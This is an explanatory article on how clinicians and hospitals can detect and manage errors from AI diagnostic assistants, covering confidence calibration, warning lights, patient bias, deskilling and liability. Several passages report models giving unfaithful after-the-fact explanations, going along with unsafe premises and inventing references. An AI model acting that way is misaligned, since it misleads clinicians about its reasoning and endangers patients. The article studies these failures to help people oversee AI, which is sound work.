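The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. The physicians who saw the light also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, so the gain could have come from the light, a reminder that the system makes mistakes, or both. A trial with two more groups, each shown only one cue, could separate the effects. The average score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or did both.

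The light could probably detect errors more easily in this trial than it could in a hospital. The three models that rated the advice were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 was rating advice from its own system. This mattered little in the trial because people had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 could recognise them as readily as anyone else's. In a hospital the errors would be its own, and it might be less likely to recognise them.

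With a natural error, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistake. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when the answers appeared as a user's but as high as 60% when they appeared as the models' own. A hospital might reduce this overconfidence by presenting the assistant's answer to the rating models as somebody else's.

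That wouldn't help if the other two models made the same error. Zöller's vignette study found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician who are both wrong. If all three models make the same mistake, their average confidence will be high and the light will be orange or green. The doctor then has a wrong answer that three models seem to support, which could be worse than having no light.

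The colour rules also have a weakness. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, an answer rated 85% would get a red light, even if answers with that rating were right 85% of the time. An answer gets a green light only if all three models report complete certainty. If they rarely do, most sound answers will be orange, and doctors will soon stop noticing the colour.

### Whether a model can tell when it is wrong

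A simpler warning would use the assistant's own confidence, which is helpful only if the confidence falls when the answer is wrong. Researchers often test this with the expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum of (share of answers in group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

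Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 54 right (90%), then gives 40 with 80% confidence and gets 28 right (70%). Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers in each group, or 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each. After every answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100. The prompt for this rating came from a 2025 study by Savage and colleagues, which had already found models to be overconfident. The calibration error was about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 and 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate of the six models but only fifth in calibration, so a hospital can't assume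 that a more accurate system also gives more reliable certainty ratings.

Calibration error also varied by specialty. Across the six models, it was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues therefore recommend reporting calibration separately for each specialty. They did not control for how hard the questions were, so they can't say why the specialties differed.

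Good calibration alone wouldn't make a useful warning, since a model could be perfectly calibrated, like the imaginary Doctor A, and still give no clue about which answers to check. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from the same collection and counted the wrong answers given with high confidence, using a threshold of 80%.

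GPT-5 got 17.2% of the questions wrong, but it was both wrong and highly confident on only 3.4%. Checking every answer below the high-confidence threshold would have caught about four in five of GPT-5's errors, but only about one in six of GPT-4o's. However, GPT-5's average confidence was 81%, so many of its right answers must also have fallen below or close to the threshold, and a doctor would have had to check those too.

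The researchers then removed the correct option from each question and added one that read "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose it only 19% of the time. Tahermazandarani and colleagues call this a failure to recognise missing evidence, which is a little unfair because the questions contained as much information as before. If the model could identify the removed answer, the new option was arguably false. Still, GPT-5 usually picked a wrong answer without flagging a problem, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. A doctor who asks an assistant to choose between two wrong diagnoses might get a similar response.

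Exam questions may also make the models look better than they are. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same confidence score to patients unlike any in their training as to a textbook case. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models and found that 88% of the most serious errors came with high stated confidence.

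Researchers have looked for better signals than a model's stated confidence. One method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this method on problems meant to expose rigid thinking, and found that leading models of the time, including o1, were still overconfident. Agreement can mislead because a model that makes the same mistake every time also gives consistent answers. Another method is to examine the model's internal activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity contains good information about whether an answer is right, but that the model's stated confidence barely reflects it. Hospitals that rent a commercial model usually can't see its internal activity, so the developer would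 have to build the warning.

### Guessing by the newest models

The models in these medical studies are at least a year old, but newer ones also guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The lowest rate in the firm's late-2026 results was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

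How many wrong answers a user sees depends on what a model knows as well as on how often it guesses:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its overall score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly, is roughly 57%. A model that knew only half of the answers and guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would be wrong on just 2% of all questions, but it would decline to answer nearly half of them.

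These results don't show how often the models guess about patients, because health is only one of the test's six subject areas and the questions test factual knowledge, not diagnosis. Guessing is also less clearly a fault in medicine, since a doctor with a puzzling patient may well want the assistant's best guess, as long as it is labelled as one. The results do show that a model's accuracy is separate from its tendency to guess rather than decline to answer, so a hospital should test for both.

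### False alarms and ignored warnings

A warning that works in a trial can be wrong most of the time in a hospital, because AI errors are much rarer there. If the AI is wrong with probability e, and the light turns red for a share s of wrong answers and a share f of right ones, then

share of red lights that mark an error = es ÷ (es + (1 − e)f)

Suppose the light catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers. If half of the advice in a trial is wrong, 89% of red lights mark an error. If only 2% of the advice is wrong, that falls to 14%, because 100 cases produce an average of 1.6 red lights for errors and 9.8 for right answers.

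Even so, this light could be useful. The reviewer in the earlier example, who corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, would reduce an AI's accuracy from 98% to 93.9% by reviewing every case. If the same reviewer checked only the cases with a red light, accuracy would be 98.15%, because 88 of every 100 answers would go through unchanged. That is only 0.15 percentage points better than the AI alone, and the gain disappears if the light flags more than about 13% of right answers. The gain would also shrink if a red light made doctors more likely to change a right answer.

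Doctors may also come to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes electronic health record prompts that encouraged more cautious prescribing for older people with diabetes. The prompts improved adherence to the guideline by about 5 percentage points in a pilot at two clinics, but showed no effect in the full trial. Qazi's physicians saw six cases in one supervised session, which is too short to tire of a warning.

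Colours may have other uses on the same screen. In the Kenyan clinics studied in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an assistant built on GPT-4o read the clinician's notes and gave feedback colour-coded by severity. A hospital that used colour to show both severity and doubt would need to make sure that nobody confused urgent advice with doubtful advice.

A doctor who takes a warning seriously still has to find the right answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. The AI disagreed with their first diagnosis in 499 cases, and they rejected its answer in 104 of them. Their doubts were partly justified, since the AI was wrong in at least 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected its answer (32%) and in 16 of the 395 where they accepted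 it (4%). But when they rejected the AI's answer, their own final diagnosis was right in only those 33 cases. In many of the others, another test or a call to a specialist would have been a better response to doubt.

Before showing a light to doctors, a hospital could run it silently on past cases with known diagnoses. About 500 cases would be enough to measure the false-alarm rate to within 3 percentage points. Measuring the share of errors the light catches is much harder, because at a 2% error rate those 500 cases would include only about ten errors. If the light caught eight of the ten, the true share it catches could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

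## Where AI errors differ from human diagnostic errors

Most remedies for diagnostic error came from research on people, who misdiagnose for reasons such as exhaustion, a memorable recent case or a colleague's misleading summary. A language model doesn't get tired, and last week's patients don't influence it unless someone includes their cases in the prompt. It makes other errors, some so similar to human ones that researchers use the same names for them. A hospital that assumes errors with the same name have the same cause may choose a remedy that can't work on software.

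### Tired doctors and unstable models

Doctors' errors vary with their circumstances. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with more self-reported major errors, though a serious error can also cause burnout. They also cite evidence that doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Sánchez adds that working memory holds only about four items, so a doctor can't weigh many diagnoses at once.

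A department can guard against some human errors, for example by having a fresh doctor reassess patients admitted at 4 a.m. A colleague may also hear doubt in a doctor's voice, whereas a confident AI error gives no such signal. But the signal from doctors is easy to overrate, since Mamede's residents in Rotterdam spent only about four seconds longer on the cases designed to mislead them.

Amoei's group lists four ways in which models fail, each with a study behind it:

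- Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) found high rates of made-up and inaccurate references in ChatGPT's medical writing.
- Hager and colleagues (2024) found that models' accuracy changed when the same clinical information came in a different order.
- Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models went along with unsafe premises instead of correcting them.
- Shyr and colleagues (2025) found that models gave inconsistent answers to identical inputs.

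Of the errors AI makes, invention is the least like those that remedies for human diagnostic error target. A tired doctor may overlook an abnormal blood result but will seldom cite an article that doesn't exist. Asking "What else could this be?" won't expose an invented finding, because a doctor answering that question assumes the findings are true. Someone has to compare the AI's answer with the chart or the patient. Checking one suspicious item is easy, but an invented reference reads much like a real one, so the doctor can't tell which item to check.

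Newer models probably do better on some of these tests, but the problems remain. In Tahermazandarani's experiment, GPT-5 usually picked a wrong answer when the options didn't include the right one, which is a mild form of accepting a false premise.

### Patients who are sure what is wrong

False premises can also come from patients. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used 1,273 cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with four possible answers. The model under test talked for three rounds with a patient played by a language model and then chose an answer.

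In one version the patient gave a plain account. In the other, the patient firmly believed in the most plausible wrong answer, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest. The patient never withheld the contrary facts, so any loss of accuracy came from the emphasis. The last column shows what happened when a second model, o1-mini, read the biased conversation and gave the final answer:

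| Model | Plain account | Biased patient | Biased patient, o1-mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |

Guessing would score 25%, so ChatGPT-3.5 did no better than guessing with the biased patient. The models' errors also tended to match the patient's belief, from 47% of errors for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for ChatGPT-3.5. Zuo's team compares this with the one-third expected if models chose at random among the three wrong answers. That baseline is a little low, because the patient always believed the most tempting wrong answer, which the models would have chosen more often anyway.

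The simulated patients never wavered, and used phrases like "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". Zuo's team calls the experiment a stress test that may overstate the effect in ordinary consultations. No doctors took the same test, so the experiment can't show that doctors would resist better. The man with cauda equina syndrome went home with a stronger laxative after telling his doctor he needed one.

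### What "anchoring" means in a model

Zuo and colleagues call what happened a form of anchoring, a term that also fits the Swiss team that stayed with erysipelas. But the mechanism is probably different. A language model produces each word with probabilities that depend on all the text so far, so a patient who keeps mentioning a slipped disc makes further text about discs more likely. Amoei and colleagues likewise suspect that anchoring in models comes from the content and order of the prompt.

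Doctors are sensitive to wording too. The two who sent away the young woman with clots in her lungs were answering a question about pneumonia that someone else had posed. The difference between doctors and models matters most when choosing a remedy. Nobody can make a doctor forget a referral letter, so the best available advice is to pause and think of alternatives. Giving a model that advice adds a sentence to a conversation that still contains the misleading wording. A hospital can instead open a new session, leave out the patient's theory, list the findings in another order and see whether the answer changes.

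### Attempts to debias models

Researchers have still tried versions of the remedies for human diagnostic errors on models. In a 2024 simulation study, Ke and colleagues set up conversations between several model roles to counter cognitive biases in clinical decisions. The panel in Microsoft's MAI-DxO works similarly and includes a devil's advocate. But if one model plays every role, the critic has the same gaps in knowledge as the doctor it criticises, which may help explain why MAI-DxO's lower-cost panel added so little to o3's accuracy.

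A simpler approach is to change the instructions. Zuo and colleagues tried three:

- Warning the model that the patient might be biased changed accuracy by anything from −2.5 to +7.8 points.
- Telling it to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions helped two models and hurt four.
- Telling it to consider all relevant medical aspects helped all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

Naming the bias did not reliably help, much as with medical students, but broadening the search helped a little. Instructions may work better in other situations, as Lopez's group found when it told GPT-5 that the clinician was uncertain.

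Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, didn't protect any of the models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B lost another 13.3 points with biased patients. Zuo's team suggests that a less random model follows the most likely continuation of a conversation more strictly, and the patient has already made the wrong continuation likely. A hospital that lowers the temperature to get consistent answers may therefore get the same mistake every time.

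Passing the conversation to o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave the largest gains. Zuo and colleagues calculate that it recovered about 90% or more of the accuracy lost to bias in five of the six models. That figure overstates how much bias it removed, because o1-mini was better at diagnosis in general and also raised scores with unbiased patients. When o1-mini diagnosed from GPT-4o's conversations, a biased patient lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 72.8%, a larger drop than when GPT-4o made the diagnosis itself.

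When o1-mini held the conversation itself, its score fell by only about two points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. The first model's questions and replies had probably carried the patient's theory into the transcript, which o1-mini read like a consultant who hears about a patient only through a resident's summary.

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. The small loss for o1-mini fits what Lopez's group found for GPT-5, which was harder to mislead at higher reasoning settings. Biased input seems to be a shrinking problem for the strongest models, but it may persist in cheaper ones, which a hospital or health app maker might choose.

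### Asking a model for its reasons

When a diagnosis from a colleague looks odd, clinicians naturally ask how the colleague reached it. They can ask a language model the same question, but its answer is more generated text and may not describe the process that produced the diagnosis. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes that process.

Many explanations fail this test. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes work by Turpin and colleagues, who steered models' answers with features of the prompt that the explanations never mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues later found after-the-fact justifications even with realistic prompts that had no such features, at rates that varied widely between models. In medicine, a model might suggest a lung clot because the triage nurse had written "clot?" but cite only the pulse and breathing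 rate as its reasons. The doctor would then see the nurse's note and the model's suggestion as two independent opinions, although the model had based its suggestion on the note.

In tests of clinical models, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. The paper compares this to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well until a case depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. A doctor who finds the explanations for a few correct answers convincing may therefore learn little about how the assistant will handle an exception. Even when the assistant gives the same answer repeatedly, its explanation may have been constructed after the fact.

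Visible reasoning still has some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. That is more reassuring for a long calculation than for diagnosing a disease the model can recognise immediately. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

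Doctors' explanations are not fully reliable either. If fast thinking is largely unconscious, as Croskerry says, a doctor who recognises a rash at a glance may work out the reasons afterwards. But researchers can test a model in a better way than by asking it to explain its answer. *A rubric landscape* points out that an explanation can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so researchers have to change something and see how the answer is affected. The MamaBench benchmark uses pairs of vignettes that differ in a single detail, which changes the right diagnosis.

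A clinician could do something similar if an assistant suggests cauda equina syndrome and gives tingling legs as its main reason. The clinician would delete the tingling and rerun the case several times, because answers vary. If the assistant still puts cauda equina syndrome first, the tingling probably mattered less than its explanation suggested. This takes time, so it suits a disputed diagnosis better than a routine one.

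### One error in many hospitals

A doctor's mistaken belief about a disease harms only that doctor's patients, and other doctors have different mistaken beliefs. Suppose 300 patients a year across a country have an unusual form of a disease, and doctors independently miss it 30% of the time, so about 90 patients get the wrong diagnosis. If every hospital instead follows the same assistant, and there is a 30% chance that it always misses this form, the expected number of missed cases is still 90, but the actual number is either zero or 300. Real models vary between runs, so the outcome would be less extreme, but the risk of one very large failure remains.

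Such a failure can be hard to see from inside any one hospital, which may treat only one or two of the 300 patients. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that hospitals were already using when researchers tested it independently. The test found that the model had a 63% chance of giving a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Sánchez, routine use had not revealed the problem.

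Using different models at different hospitals would spread the risk less than one might hope. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment that ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

An update can also change an AI's errors everywhere it is used at once, and a better average score doesn't guarantee a better second opinion. In the audit example from Amoei's group, the AI was wrong in 75 of 1,000 cases, and the clinician was also wrong in 15 of those. If an update cut the AI's errors to 60 but the clinician was also wrong in 30 of them, the vendor could truthfully advertise a 20% reduction in errors. But the AI could then correct only 65 of the clinician's 95 mistakes, down from 80, and even someone who resolved every disagreement correctly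 would leave 30 cases wrong instead of 15.

### Loss of skill among the checkers

Clinicians are supposed to catch the AI's errors, but relying on it may make them worse at this. The best-known evidence comes from experienced Polish doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to spot adenomas, a type of precancerous growth. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced. In the three months afterwards, when the AI was available only on some days, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

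*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms of this study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. The study included only 19 doctors, and the researchers didn't report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

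A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
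| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The drop in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, so the Norwegian result narrowly excludes a lasting loss of that size, although the two studies counted different things.

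Both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But a hospital that adopts an assistant usually keeps it, so the Polish conditions are closer to what its doctors would experience.

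Spotting a polyp is also a different skill from rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Lenharo describes a trial that came closer to testing the second skill, though in software engineers. Researchers at Anthropic gave 52 engineers a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did particularly badly at finding errors in code. This suggests that trainees may be at greater risk than experts, because they may never acquire the skill.

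Even a modest loss of skill would change when review is worthwhile. The reviewer in the earlier example raises accuracy as long as the AI is wrong more than 11% of the time. If that reviewer corrected 32% of wrong answers instead of 40%, the AI would have to be wrong more than 13.5% of the time for review to raise accuracy. That is a relative loss of a fifth, about the size of the Polish drop.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

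A doctor who spots a possible AI error also has to be willing to act on it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported for Axios in November on experiments with mock jurors, which researchers had published in 2025 and March 2026. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one scenario, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the patient sued:

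| What jurors learned about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors saw how often its all-clear results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In a second scenario, about a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the disease. In both scenarios, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. Real lawsuits would have the same slant, because a doctor who correctly overrules an AI seldom harms anyone and seldom gets sued, so jurors seldom see those cases.

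The result gives doctors a reason to follow up everything the AI flags. Dismissing a flag that proves correct could lose them a lawsuit, while ordering an unnecessary scan probably won't. The researchers worry that the extra follow-up would cost patients money and make them anxious. Doctors face less pressure when they suspect a disease the AI has missed, since they can order the test without much legal risk. Liability may therefore discourage doctors from rejecting false alarms more than it discourages them from catching missed diagnoses.

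The radiologist's workflow also affected jurors' judgments. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's helps keep errors independent and might also protect doctors in court, though it takes more time.

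People seem to judge doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice when that advice matches standard care, but not when it departs from it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose, after which the patient was harmed. Americans rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the advice matched standard care, they gave accepting it 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. When the advice departed from standard care, the ratings were about the same (5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting). German physicians, who serve as court experts in such cases, also judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice.

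These participants all judged a short written case without hearing lawyers or debating with other jurors, and most real claims settle out of court. The percentages therefore predict verdicts poorly, but doctors may change their behaviour simply because they expect to be blamed. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association also wants hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors if they required doctors to use a particular product. Showing jurors the AI's error rate would be simpler, and in the first experiment it made participants more lenient.

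### Rerunning, testing and correcting a model

Some of the differences between models and human clinicians make models easier to oversee. Zuo's main comparison ran 1,273 cases three times with each of six models and two kinds of patient, for a total of 45,828 consultations. No hospital could ask its doctors to do that many, and the doctors would remember the cases when they saw them again. A model retains nothing from earlier sessions unless someone gives it access to them, so testers can repeat a case with one detail changed and attribute any consistent difference in the results to that detail.

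Hospitals can also use tests to choose which model to buy. In the safety test in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), GPT-5.4 performed best when given a suitable prompt, so the researchers then gave it to physicians in a randomised trial. The 101 physicians did better with access to the model than with conventional resources, although some never used it.

A good score is less informative if the model was trained on the test questions. Zuo and colleagues warn that this may have happened with their public exam cases. A hospital's own past cases are safer to test with, as long as it keeps them private. Even a large collection can only reveal errors on the kinds of patient it includes, so 10,000 ordinary skin infections won't show how an assistant handles necrotizing fasciitis.

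If a test reveals that an assistant misses necrotizing fasciitis, the developer can try to correct it for every hospital at once. Teaching doctors the same lesson would mean reaching each of them separately, and Mamede's residents were protected only against errors involving the diseases they had studied. But like any update, the correction could introduce new errors elsewhere, so hospitals should rerun all their test cases, not just the ones that prompted the correction. Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to name people who can switch the assistant off and who must order a new audit after any significant change. These people can order the audit only if the vendor tells them that the model has changed.
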